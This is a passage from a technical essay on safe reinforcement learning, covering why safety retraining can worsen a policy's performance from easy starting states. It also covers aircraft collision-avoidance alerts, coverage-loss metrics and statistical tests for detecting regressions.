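*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) aims for a weaker, probabilistic guarantee and generates training scenarios in a sequence meant to improve it. Such guarantees usually limit the probability of failure over a distribution of scenarios, so they can hold even if the policy always fails from one rare start. A certificate from PS2-RL, by contrast, applies to each start separately.

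## Why performance on easy starting states can fall

Retraining a policy to be safer can make it worse from starting states it used to handle. It may fail where the old policy was safe, or it may stay safe but do its job less well, such as by driving a car very slowly on a dry, empty road.

If the policy observes the whole starting condition, a single policy can be safe from every feasible start, so any new failures are avoidable and come from training. Task performance doesn't have to fall either if the dynamics are deterministic and the old policy was completely safe from a given start, because a new policy can copy the old actions along that path and behave differently elsewhere. But a start counts as easy if it is reliably solved, which allows for a small risk of failure. If driving more slowly is the only way to remove that risk, meeting a stricter safety objective means worse task performance.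 Copying also fails when the policy can't tell an easy start from a hard one.

### Forgetting starts that training no longer visits

The policy uses the same network weights from every starting state, so training on hard starts also changes what it does from easy ones. For example, suppose a policy has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. At an easy start it observes (1, 0) and the right output is 1. At a hard start it observes (1, 1) and the right output is 0. The weights (1, 0) give the right output at the easy start, but they also give 1 at the hard start. If training then uses only the hard start, gradient descent lowers both weights equally until the output there is 0, at weights (0.5, −0.5). This lowers the output at the easy start to 0.5. The weights (1, −1) would give the right output at both starts, and gradient descent finds them if training keeps including the easy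 start.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found the same effect in much larger networks. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg from a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. The policy had already learned the last two stages. Further training began at the first stage, so the arm rarely reached the stages it knew. After 100,000 steps, its success rate at the final stage had fallen to zero. When it reached the later stages again, it relearned them slowly, and it performed almost the same overall as a policy trained from scratch.

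The most effective remedy was to store states from the original training and penalise the new policy for acting differently from the old one in them. With this penalty, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. A similar penalty failed completely when applied to the states the new policy visited, because it also made the arm imitate the old policy in the first two stages, which the old policy had never learned.

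In that task the forgotten states come late in an episode, but a policy can forget easy starting states for the same reason whenever training shifts to other states. Feasibility-Guided Exploration is designed to make this shift. In ToyLevels, easy starts make up 90% of the base distribution, but once the classifier recognises them as feasible, easy starts drawn from that distribution account for only 1.8% of episodes. The method therefore relies on its rehearsal buffer to keep performance on them from falling.

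A policy can also forget how to handle a start even if the starting distribution never changes. If a safe episode has a return of 0, REINFORCE gets no gradient from a start that the policy has mastered. Updates from other starts still change the weights, and nothing corrects their effect on the mastered start until the policy begins to fail there. The correction comes quickly if that start is common, but the policy may keep failing for a long time from a start that is easy but rare.

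Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied this mechanism in language models, where the algorithm learns nothing from a problem if all the sampled answers to it are correct. They saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them for supervised training, first in their original order and then, in a separate run, shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. For example, one model's success rate on each coding problem ended an average of 12.4 percentage points below its earlier peak after training in the original order, compared with 4.3 points after shuffled training. Since both versions used the same answers, the order must have caused the difference.

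Mixing in old answers, or replay, reduced forgetting in all six cases but lowered the final success rate in three of them. Replay takes up training effort that could have gone into new skills. It may also be too weak to prevent much forgetting. In *ACCRUE* (2026), large robot models trained on one task after another had a final forgetting score of 0.53 with ordinary replay and 0.04 with the paper's own method. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Even if that is generally true, forgetting still erased all the benefit of the robot arm's earlier training.

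Methods that preserve old behaviour also preserve its faults. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) combined PPO with a penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The resulting policy forgot less than CPO, a standard safe algorithm, but heavily violated the safety limits. Adding a penalty for violations made it about as safe as CPO, and it still forgot less. A broader comparison, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), found that existing methods generally failed to stay safe and avoid forgetting at the same time. However, the robots in that study lost whole legs between tasks, a much harsher change than a new mix of starting states.

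### When reward and safety pull in different directions

Performance on easy starting states can fall even if training visits them constantly, because a change that improves safety may reduce reward. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) describes this conflict using two gradients, one for reward and one for safety. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights improves its objective fastest. The gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90°.

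Suppose the reward gradient is (2, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1), so the angle between them is 135°. The table shows how much each possible update changes the two objectives per unit of step size.

| Update | Change in reward | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient, (2, 0) | +4 | −2 |
| Safety gradient, (−1, 1) | −2 | +2 |
| Average of the two, (0.5, 0.5) | +1 | 0 |
| Average after projection, (0.5, 1) | +1 | +0.5 |

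Some algorithms alternate between the first two updates, which here produces no net change in safety. Gu and colleagues instead remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other gradient, then average what is left. This improves both objectives unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In that case, nothing is left to average, and any small change to the weights that improves one objective harms the other.

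Projection doesn't protect each starting state, because both gradients are averages over starts. An update can raise the average reward while making the car needlessly slow from some easy starts.

Many algorithms combine the objectives by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each failure. If the penalty is too high, the policy gives up a lot of reward to remove very small risks. Suppose braking early from a hard start reduces the reward by 5 and the chance of a crash by 1 in 10. That is worthwhile if the penalty for a crash is above 50. From an easy start, slowing down reduces the reward by 1 and the chance of a crash by 1 in 100,000, which is worthwhile only if the penalty is above 100,000. Any penalty between 50 and 100,000 makes the policy brake early from the hard start without slowing it from the easy one.

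An algorithm that adjusts the penalty automatically can overshoot that range, even though the range looks wide. In ToyLevels, no policy can get the failure rate below 9.99%. If the designers set a limit of 9%, every policy breaks it, so the algorithm raises the penalty at every update until it reaches whatever cap they have imposed. By then, the policy may be giving up reward from every easy start without being able to offset the failures from impossible ones.

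### Nuisance alerts in aircraft collision avoidance

A safety filter can worsen performance without changing the policy, by overriding actions that were already safe. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews aviation's decades of experience with this problem. Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems likely, tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both pilots respond.

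TCAS assumes that each aircraft will keep its present velocity, and it issues an alert when the projected time to closest approach and the miss distance are both too small. This produces many nuisance alerts near busy airports, where pilots often use sight to keep a safe distance from other aircraft. Because danger is so rare, nuisance alerts can far outnumber useful ones even when the false alarm rate is low. If one encounter in 10,000 were dangerous and the system also alerted in 1% of the others, pilots would get about 100 nuisance alerts for every useful one. Katz and colleagues warn that unnecessary alerts cause fatigue and distrust. A pilot who distrusts the system may ignore a real warning, so nuisance alerts can reduce safety as well as performance.

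The developers of its successor, ACAS X, made the trade-off explicit by assigning a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. The version that gives vertical instructions describes the state of an encounter by the two aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time until they lose horizontal separation. A computer works backwards from the possible collision to calculate the expected penalty for each instruction in each state. The aircraft carries the results as a table and selects the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

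Suppose the penalty is 1 for an instruction and 10,000 for a collision. An instruction is then worth issuing now only if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000 compared with waiting. ACAS X may wait at first when two aircraft are in level flight at nearly the same altitude, because it isn't yet clear which one will end up higher. An early instruction might be unnecessary or send the aircraft the wrong way.

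The calculation can't determine how many nuisance alerts are acceptable to prevent one collision. The developers spent 15 months adjusting the system between rounds of simulation. They measured safety by the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, and nuisance by how often the system alerted in encounters that weren't dangerous. Nine months of operational flights then showed that the alerts needed further changes. Katz and colleagues say that ACAS X dramatically reduced unwanted alerts, which means that much of the nuisance under TCAS came from its crude predictions and wasn't necessary for safety.

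### One cautious behaviour for every condition

Better predictions don't help if the policy lacks the information to make them. For example, a car whose sensors reach 40 m in fog must be able to stop within that distance for a stationary obstacle. By the earlier braking formula, and ignoring reaction time, it can drive at 25.3 m/s on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 m/s², but only at 8.9 m/s on ice, where it can brake at 1 m/s². If the policy can't distinguish the two roads, it has to keep to 8.9 m/s on both, so every foggy trip on a dry road takes nearly three times as long.

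*PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) also criticises domain randomisation because it tends to produce overly conservative policies when conditions vary widely. One remedy is to estimate the hidden parameter from recent observations, as a car can do by braking lightly. Another is to measure the real machine first and randomise only what remains uncertain, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends for tasks that need precision. If measurements showed that the car can always brake at 6 m/s² or more, it could drive at 21.9 m/s in the fog.

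The performance lost to caution is easy to misread in published results. *GzDRL* (2026) trained policies to balance an inverted pendulum on a quadrotor, with either fixed physical parameters or parameters that varied by up to 10%. The policy trained with varied parameters scored 7% lower during training (398 against 428) but 46% higher on 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters (643 against 440). The training scores don't establish that it lost performance on the fixed model, because each policy was scored under its own training conditions and the gap is small beside standard deviations of more than 130. Measuring any loss would require testing both policies on the fixed model after training.

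### Reward against coverage

Some of the apparent conflict between reward and safety may come from too little training on the right starting states. So and colleagues tested this by adding a second goal to ToyLevels, which was to minimise control effort while staying safe. They used two safe learning algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and Sauté RL, which adds the remaining safety budget to the policy's observations. They trained each algorithm with starting states from domain randomisation and with starting states from Feasibility-Guided Exploration.

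For each algorithm, So and colleagues varied the setting that controls how heavily unsafe behaviour counts, and plotted each run's reward against its coverage. The runs that no other run beats on both measures form the *Pareto frontier*. Feasibility-Guided Exploration greatly improved this frontier for both algorithms. It reached combinations of reward and coverage that domain randomisation did not reach at any setting they tried, so the starting distribution caused part of the apparent trade-off between the two.

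It is unclear how large that part is on other tasks. ToyLevels is unusually favourable because the agent observes its position and needs a long run of shifts only from hard starts. It can therefore learn to make those shifts from hard starts without making unnecessary ones from easy starts. In the fog example, no choice of training starts would let the car drive faster on the dry road unless it could also learn to detect friction. The plot also can't show whether a run with higher coverage lost some easy starts while gaining more hard ones. A frontier consists of the best runs from a search over settings, so an engineer who trains once may do considerably worse.

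### Whether a safety filter can be free

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argue that enforcing safety need not reduce performance. They call a filter *perfect* if the action it outputs always keeps the system in the feasible set, and if it leaves unchanged any action proposed by the policy that would already do so. They prove that a policy that is optimal when trained with a perfect filter performs as well as the best policy that never fails, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

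The result holds because a perfect filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones, so choosing the best proposal amounts to choosing the best safe action. This is true in every feasible state, so the result covers each starting state separately. With deterministic dynamics, every state along a safe run is feasible, so a perfect filter would not change the old policy's actions from any start where that policy was already safe.

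The comparison is with the best *safe* policy, so the theorem doesn't rule out a loss relative to a faster policy that takes risks. Its assumptions are also demanding:

- **The filter knows the exact feasible set.** Grid methods can compute this set only for small systems. A filter that underestimates it, for instance because its backup policy brakes too gently, intervenes too early.
- **Every training episode begins in the feasible set.** This is easy to arrange with a perfect filter, because the filter already requires that set. Without one, designers usually don't know which starts qualify.
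- **The dynamics and the reward don't change.** Worn tyres shrink the feasible set, and a filter computed for new tyres would then allow crashes.
- **The filter observes the full state.** If it can't observe friction, it has to assume the worst, and the car in the fog is back to 8.9 m/s.
- **Every possible outcome of a safe action is safe.** This works if disturbances have a known limit. The model behind ACAS X gives other aircraft random accelerations with no upper limit, so a collision always has some probability and the developers had to weigh it against other costs.
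- **Training gets close to the optimum from every state.** Ordinary training optimises an average, which says little about rare starts.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car in two tasks, with five training seeds each. One filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that the car could still stop safely, and it allowed no violations during training. Another used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the two unfiltered algorithms. The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones in both tasks. In one task, the filter that simulated ahead led to significantly higher reward, perhaps because the car wasted less time on unsafe attempts.

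These results show that a good filter can work with little loss of performance, but the test conditions were favorable. The obstacles never moved, and the car could make itself safe by stopping, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. Oh and colleagues also chose the learned filter's threshold separately for each task to get high reward and few violations. They report average reward over random starts, which could stay the same even if the filter made the car slower from a few easy ones.

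## Measuring losses on easy starting states

A policy's overall safety can rise while it becomes worse from many starts. Suppose engineers run an old policy and its retrained successor from the same 10,000 feasible starts, in a simulator with deterministic dynamics:

| | New policy safe | New policy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy safe | 8,820 | 180 | 9,000 |
| Old policy fails | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
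| Total | 9,520 | 480 | 10,000 |

Safety rises from 90% to 95.2%. The new policy is safe on 700 of the 1,000 starting states where the old one was unsafe, a coverage gain of 70%. It is also unsafe on 180 of the 9,000 where the old one was safe, a coverage loss of 2%.

The two overall figures come from the table's row and column totals, which are compatible with any number of losses from 0 to 480. The losses may also be concentrated in a small group of starts. If 200 of the 9,000 easy starts are slow approaches on slippery roads, all 180 losses could be among them. The new policy would then fail from 90% of those approaches and from none of the other easy starts.

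Benchmarks for robot arms usually publish only the totals. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked how often totals can prove that a new policy beat the previous best. They counted an improvement as proven if it would be statistically significant under every table that fits the published scores. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, only 19.8% of the claimed improvements passed. The others may still be real. It is even harder to tell from totals which starts a policy lost.

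### The coverage metrics and who else is in the comparison

So and colleagues define coverage gain, coverage loss and two related metrics as probabilities over starting conditions drawn at random from the base distribution. For each starting condition, s_m is 1 if method m is safe and 0 if it fails. The variable s_any is 1 if any training run of any method, including the cut-down versions of their own algorithm, is safe. The variable s_DR is 1 if any run of the baseline, domain randomisation, is safe.

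| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Safety rate | P(s_m = 1, given s_any = 1) |
| Coverage gain | P(s_m = 1, given s_any = 1 and s_DR = 0) |
| Coverage loss | P(s_m = 0, given s_DR = 1) |
| Unique coverage | u_m divided by the sum of u over all methods, where u_m = P(s_m = 1 and every other method fails) |

The condition s_any = 1 stands in for feasibility, so a method's score depends on which other methods it is compared with. Suppose the old and new policies in the opening example are the only ones compared. The 300 starts that neither solves then drop out, so the new policy's safety rate becomes 9,520/9,700, or 98.1%, and its coverage gain becomes 100%. With one run of each policy, a gain of 100% is almost automatic, because a start that the old policy fails counts as feasible only if the new policy solves it. If someone adds a third method that solves the remaining 300 starts, the new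 policy's safety rate drops to 95.2% and its gain to 70%, although the policy hasn't changed.

Coverage gains are therefore not comparable between papers that compare different sets of policies. A public list of starting states that at least one policy has solved would help, as long as everyone recomputed their scores whenever the list grew. Coverage loss does not have this problem, because its denominator includes only starting states that the baseline solves.

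When two methods are compared, a unique coverage of 1 means that the method's safe set contains the other's. This does not always hold for three methods, although So and colleagues say that a value of 1 means the safe set contains those of all the others. Suppose only method A solves one start, while B and C both solve another start from which A fails. A is the only method with a unique start, so its unique coverage is 1 even though its safe set does not contain those of B and C. If a second copy of A is then added to the comparison, no start is unique to any method and the metric is undefined.

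### Two training runs of the same method

Under these definitions, a start is easy if any of the baseline's three training runs solved it. Suppose each run solves 95% of feasible starts and failures are independent. Then at least one of the three runs solves 99.99% of feasible starts. A fourth run of the same method fails on 5% of those, so its coverage loss is 5%. Its coverage gain is also large, because it solves 95% of the few starts that all three earlier runs missed.

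If a start counts as easy after a single success, the measured loss also depends on the number of baseline runs. Suppose every run solves 90% of starts and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others, so the average success rate is again 95%. With one baseline run, another run of the same method shows a loss of 2.6%. With three, the loss is 4.4%, because the extra runs add mostly unreliable starts to the easy set.

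If the runs failed on exactly the same starting states, there would be no coverage loss, so the size of the loss depends on how much their failures overlap. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured this overlap for image classifiers. Two networks that differed only in their random initial weights each had an accuracy of 78.3% on the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one network with the other turns 5.2% of all images from right to wrong, compared with 17% if their errors were independent. The overlap was therefore substantial, but the second network still misclassified 6.6% of the images the first classified correctly, which is the equivalent of coverage loss.

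Those networks only label images, and control policies may overlap less. In relay experiments by Lan and colleagues, policies from different runs of the same algorithm often fell when one took over from another.

A coverage loss of 2% is hard to interpret without a *baseline-against-baseline control*. For this control, engineers train extra baseline runs, leave them out of the definition of easy, and score them as if they were the new method. *NeutronGym* (2026), which tests language-model agents on designing neutron instruments, makes this kind of comparison by applying the same paired test to two training seeds of one method as to different methods.

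If the control shows a loss of 1.5% and the new method 2%, the safety objective accounts for only about half a percentage point. The other 1.5 points still matter to an operator who replaces the old policy, because the machine will now fail from those starts too.

### Starts that the baseline passed by luck

Random environments add a selection effect. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of success from every start because of random gusts of wind. Engineers run it once from each start and label the successes easy. When they run the same policy again from the easy starts, it fails from about 10% of them. They measure a coverage loss of 10% even though the policy hasn't changed, because the first test selected starts where the wind happened to be favorable during that run.

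A stricter entry requirement only partly solves the problem. A starting state from which the policy succeeds 90% of the time still has a 35% chance of passing ten runs out of ten, and the policy will still fail from it 10% of the time afterwards.

The remedy is to use one set of runs to decide which starts are easy, then discard those runs and test both policies in new ones. In this example, an unchanged policy and its predecessor would both fail 10% of the time in the new runs, and the difference would correctly be zero. The loss in a random environment is this difference in failure rates. Counting the starts that flipped from safe to unsafe would overstate the loss, because with one new run of each policy, 9% of starts would flip that way by chance and another 9% would flip the other way.

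Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, apply the same ratio as coverage loss to language models by measuring the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. They remove the randomness by always taking each model's most probable next word fragment. Randomness can't always be removed so easily with simulated robots, and Jiang and colleagues note that repeated runs in the benchmarks they audited were not exactly identical. Running the old policy twice from each start shows how many outcomes flip because of this noise.

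### The same starts for both policies

The old and new policies should face the same starting states and, in a random environment, the same random events. If a gust hits the old policy's aircraft after three seconds, it should hit the new policy's aircraft at the same time. The simulator can arrange this by tying each random number to a time and a cause. A single shared stream of random numbers works less well, because policies that act differently may soon use the numbers for different events.

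Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, calculate how much precision the matching adds. Their benchmark generates random arrangements of a household shelf, which laboratories can rebuild to compare robots. Suppose each policy makes J attempts from each of K starts. Let σ² be the variance of the success rate between starts, B the average chance variance of one attempt, and f the fraction of starts that the policies share. The variance of the measured difference in success is then

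2[(1 − f)σ² + B/J] / K.

For example, suppose a policy always succeeds from half the starts and succeeds half the time from the rest. Then σ² = 0.0625 and B = 0.125. The table shows the number of starts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Attempts per start | Different starts for each policy | Same starts for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,178 | 785 |
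| 5 | 550 | 157 |

Testing the two policies on different starts would still require 393 starts even with unlimited attempts at each, because chance still affects which starts are drawn. With the same starts, the number required by the formula shrinks towards zero as attempts increase. That can't be right for regressions, because the formula assumes that a start's difficulty affects both policies equally, whereas a regression is a start that has become harder for only one of them. Repeating a few matched starts can't reveal a loss on other starts, so it is better to add starts than attempts.

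Gläßer and colleagues also warn that developers may tune their robots to a test set they know. Jiang and colleagues measured two forms of this problem, reusing particular starts and using a narrow range of starts, and found that the narrow range was a much bigger problem. When they drew new test starts for the LIBERO benchmark from the same generator, success changed by less than one percentage point. In another benchmark, CALVIN, the official test always places the blocks in the same positions. When they drew positions from the range used in training, one policy completed an average of 3.14 tasks out of five instead of 4.17.

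*Mulligan* (2026), on robots that learn tasks such as threading a nut, describes a sensible compromise. On two of its tasks, all policies in a round are tested from the same starting states, and each new round uses new ones. The evaluators don't know which policy they are watching. In simulation, generating new starting states takes almost no effort.

### Dividing the starts into strata

A random sample can miss the groups that matter most. In ToyLevels, 10,000 draws from the base distribution contain one hard start on average. Engineers can instead divide the starts into *strata*, such as ranges of closing speed and road friction, and test a few thousand from each. This gives a loss estimate for each stratum, and a weighted average of these estimates gives an overall figure.

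The engineers should fix the strata before they see any results. If they test 20 strata separately at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" loss even if nothing has changed. If they can redraw the boundaries afterwards, they can almost always find such a stratum, or hide a real loss. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of strata, so that each of the 20 is tested at 0.25%. *NeutronGym* reports more than a dozen uncorrected tests and advises readers to treat only p-values below 0.001 as confirmatory.

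### When a training run counts as one observation

For an engineer about to install a particular network, each start is one observation, so 180 losses among 9,000 easy starts give a precise estimate of that network's loss rate, 2% ± 0.3 percentage points. A researcher who claims that a training method causes no losses needs several training runs, because each run counts as one observation however many starts are tested.

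Suppose the researcher trains five pairs of policies, one in each pair with the old method and one with the new, and subtracts the old method's loss from the new method's. The differences are 0.4, 1.1, 0.2, 2.6 and 0.7 percentage points, averaging 1.0. For five runs, *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) calculates a 95% interval as the average plus or minus 2.776 standard errors, which here gives −0.2 to 2.2 points. Even if every policy were tested on 10,000 starting states, these differences would be compatible with both no effect and a loss of more than two points.

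With three runs instead of five, the multiplier rises to 4.303 and the interval for the same spread is twice as wide. The quartiles that So and colleagues plotted for their three runs show how much the runs varied, but they are not confidence intervals. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes the result of three training seeds as "a range and not an interval".

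A similar error occurs when trials share equipment or an operator. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot evaluation, recommends resampling whole tasks, runs or sites when calculating uncertainty. It also counts an episode of 1,000 steps as one trial.

### Why McNemar's test can miss a regression

*McNemar's test* is the standard test for paired successes and failures. It excludes the starts where the two policies have the same outcome and compares the number lost, b, with the number gained, c. If the policies are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to be a loss as a gain.

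*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which applies the test to robot trials with matched starts and matched policy noise, uses exact coin-toss probabilities for fewer than 25 disagreements. With 2 starts lost and 10 gained, for example, the p-value is 0.039. For larger numbers it calculates

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The opening example has b = 180 and c = 700, which gives 306. This is overwhelming evidence that the new policy is safer overall.

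If the new policy had instead lost 440 starts and gained 440, the statistic would be 0.001 and the p-value 0.97, even though the policy would fail from almost 5% of the starts that used to be easy. McNemar's test only tests the net change, so a gain of equal size can hide any loss. *NeutronGym* reports the number of disagreements with each p-value, but listing b and c separately would let readers see the losses.

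Detecting a difference between policies also takes many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that a matched design, which runs both policies from the same starts, needs 57 starts to detect a 20-point difference in success rate. By the standard formula, an unmatched design needs about 93 trials per policy to tell success rates of 50% and 70% apart. The figure of 57 assumes that the two policies have different outcomes on 30% of starts. If they had different outcomes on 50%, the matched design would need 96 starts and would no longer save trials.

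The policies in the opening example disagree on only 8.8% of starts. By the same formula, about 254 matched starts would give an 80% chance of detecting the 5.2-point improvement. Those starts would include only four or five losses, so a study large enough to detect the improvement would provide very little evidence about what the new policy had lost.

Tests on physical robots are usually smaller still, with a median of about 20 trials per condition in the survey. If the true loss rate on easy starts is 2%, there is a 67% chance that 20 trials from those starts will include no losses. According to the survey, a group at the Toyota Research Institute recommends 50 hardware trials or 200 simulated ones per policy, task and condition. At the same 2% rate, even 200 trials would include only about four losses.

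### Showing that a loss is small enough

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that failing to find a significant loss is not evidence that there is none. The test may have been too small to detect one. In a *non-inferiority test*, the null hypothesis is that the new policy is unacceptably worse, and the policy passes only if the data rule this out.

The test needs a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The evaluators choose it before they see the data. They calculate a confidence interval for the loss in performance and check that the whole interval is below the margin. In the opening example, suppose they would accept a loss of up to 0.5% on easy starts. The interval for the loss runs from 1.7% to 2.3%, so the new policy fails the test despite being much safer overall.

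The choice of margin deserves scrutiny. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, which concerns image models, sets the margin at half the benefit of an established method or twice the standard error of the original model's score, whichever is larger. The standard-error figure prevents an impossibly strict margin, but a noisier measurement can then allow a larger loss. For a car or an aircraft, the margin should be based on how many additional accidents would be tolerable, and evaluators should run more trials if the measurement is too noisy for that margin.

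If the true loss rate is p, a test of n independent easy starts finds no losses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, so 3,000 starts without a loss give a bound of 0.1%. One loss in 3,000 starts raises the bound to 0.16%. The normal approximation is useless when there are no losses because its interval has zero width, and *Physical AI* recommends Wilson or exact intervals for rates near 0% and 100%.

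The 0.1% bound applies to the distribution the starts were drawn from. If a dangerous region comes up once in 10,000 draws, a test of 3,000 starts has a 74% chance of never sampling it. The starts also have to be independent draws, so 3,000 neighbouring grid points don't qualify. If the margin is meant to apply to each stratum, each one needs its own 3,000 starts.

### Checking task return as well

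Engineers can detect a policy that stays safe but does its job worse by comparing the two policies' returns from each start that both handle safely. Starts where either policy fails belong in the coverage figures, because if they were included here, a car that crashed after ten seconds might appear to have made a quick trip.

The average return is a poor summary because, like the overall safety rate, it can hide losses on some starts behind gains on others. Suppose both policies are safe from 8,820 starts, and the new one makes 8,000 of the trips 1% faster and the other 820 trips 8% slower. The average improves slightly, even though more than 9% of trips are noticeably slower. It would be better to choose a threshold in advance, say a 5% increase in trip time, and report the share of starts that exceed it. This share can have its own margin.

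In a random environment, the threshold should apply to the average over several fresh runs from each start. Otherwise, ordinary variation between runs will put some starts over the threshold even if the policy hasn't changed.

### Tests that can stop early

Evaluators often check the results after a batch of trials and run more trials if the results are inconclusive. With an ordinary test, this makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, applied a standard fixed-size test repeatedly to simulated data and found that its false positive rate exceeded the 5% limit.

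Their alternative, STEP, is a *sequential test*. The evaluators choose a maximum number of trials, and the method calculates in advance which results justify stopping at each point, so that the total chance of a false positive across all the checks stays within 5%. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests. In a towel-folding task where two versions of a policy succeeded 56% and 92% of the time, it reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials of each version, depending on the maximum, instead of the 50 the team had run.

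Smaller differences still took many trials to detect. Success rates of 59% and 68% were statistically indistinguishable after 100 trials, as were 68% and 76%. If those were the true rates, the evaluators would have needed about 500 trials per policy to tell them apart. STEP is also poorly suited to finding regressions, because it uses only each policy's total number of successes and ignores which trials began from matching starts.

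A later test, N-SCORE, works with any score between 0 and 1, so it can also compare task returns after rescaling. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, report that it needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests. It keeps a running product that begins at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the product by

1 + ξ × (new score − old score),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better on average, the product has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluators can therefore stop as soon as it gets there. This remains valid when both policies face the same start.

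The same construction can test for non-inferiority if the evaluators add the margin to the difference in scores. With a margin of 1% and ξ = 1, each start where both policies succeed multiplies the product by 1.01. The product passes 20 after 302 such starts, almost the same number as the 3/n rule gives. But a single lost start multiplies the product by 0.01, which takes another 463 starts to make up. With ξ = 0.5, a run with no losses takes 601 starts, but each loss adds only 137 more. This more cautious setting is better if the evaluators expect a few losses.

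Comparing many policies requires a further correction. Ten policies form 45 pairs, so dividing a 5% error limit equally leaves 0.11% for each pair. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) concentrates trials on the policies that are hardest to separate. When one comparison is settled, its share of the error limit passes to the others. The method needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than existing rigorous methods. But it ranks policies by average performance, so the top policy may still fail from many easy starting states that it used to handle.

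### Weighting by probability or by volume

A single coverage-loss figure also depends on how much each start counts. For example, So and colleagues draw their test starts from the base distribution, so common starts count more than rare ones. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, instead weight by volume, measuring the share of a region of possible inputs in which the network chooses an action that breaks a safety rule, such as turning towards a nearby obstacle. They found that networks with similarly high rewards could have very different violation rates. They also caution that this rate is not the probability of a violation in normal use, because some inputs are much more common than others.

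Volume has the advantage that a rare region can't disappear from the result just because it is rare. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a car closes at 8 m/s on another one 40 m ahead, on roads where its strongest braking ranges from 1 to 8 m/s². Stopping takes at most 32 m, so every one of these starts is feasible. The old policy handles them all, but the new one fails whenever the strongest braking is below 4 m/s². If such roads make up 1% of trips, the same loss has three different sizes:

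| Weighting | Coverage loss |
|---|---|
| Probability in use | 1% |
| Volume, measured in braking strength | 43% |
| Volume, measured in stopping distance | 86% |

Braking strength and stopping distance describe the same roads, but the figures differ because stopping distance is inversely proportional to braking strength. A given change in braking strength therefore changes stopping distance more on slippery roads.

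Probability weighting is the right choice for predicting accidents if the probabilities come from the roads where the car will drive. The training distribution can't supply these probabilities, because if it is uniform, weighting by it is the same as weighting by volume in the coordinates the designers chose. When nobody knows how common each condition will be, a table of losses by stratum is more useful than a single probability-weighted or volume-weighted loss. An operator in a snowy region can read the rows for slippery roads, where a policy with a 1% loss overall may fail every time.

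## Searching for failures and regressions that random tests miss

A test of 3,000 starts without a failure bounds the failure rate at about 0.1%, which is far too high for many machines. Tighter bounds quickly require much more testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. The company would need to test its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is good enough to sell. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence requires 300 million miles without an accident.

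Tests are easier to run in simulation, but finding a rare failure by random testing can still take more episodes than training did. Uesato and colleagues trained a policy that keeps a simulated humanoid standing and fails about once in 110,000 episodes. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, but a random test needs about 330,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

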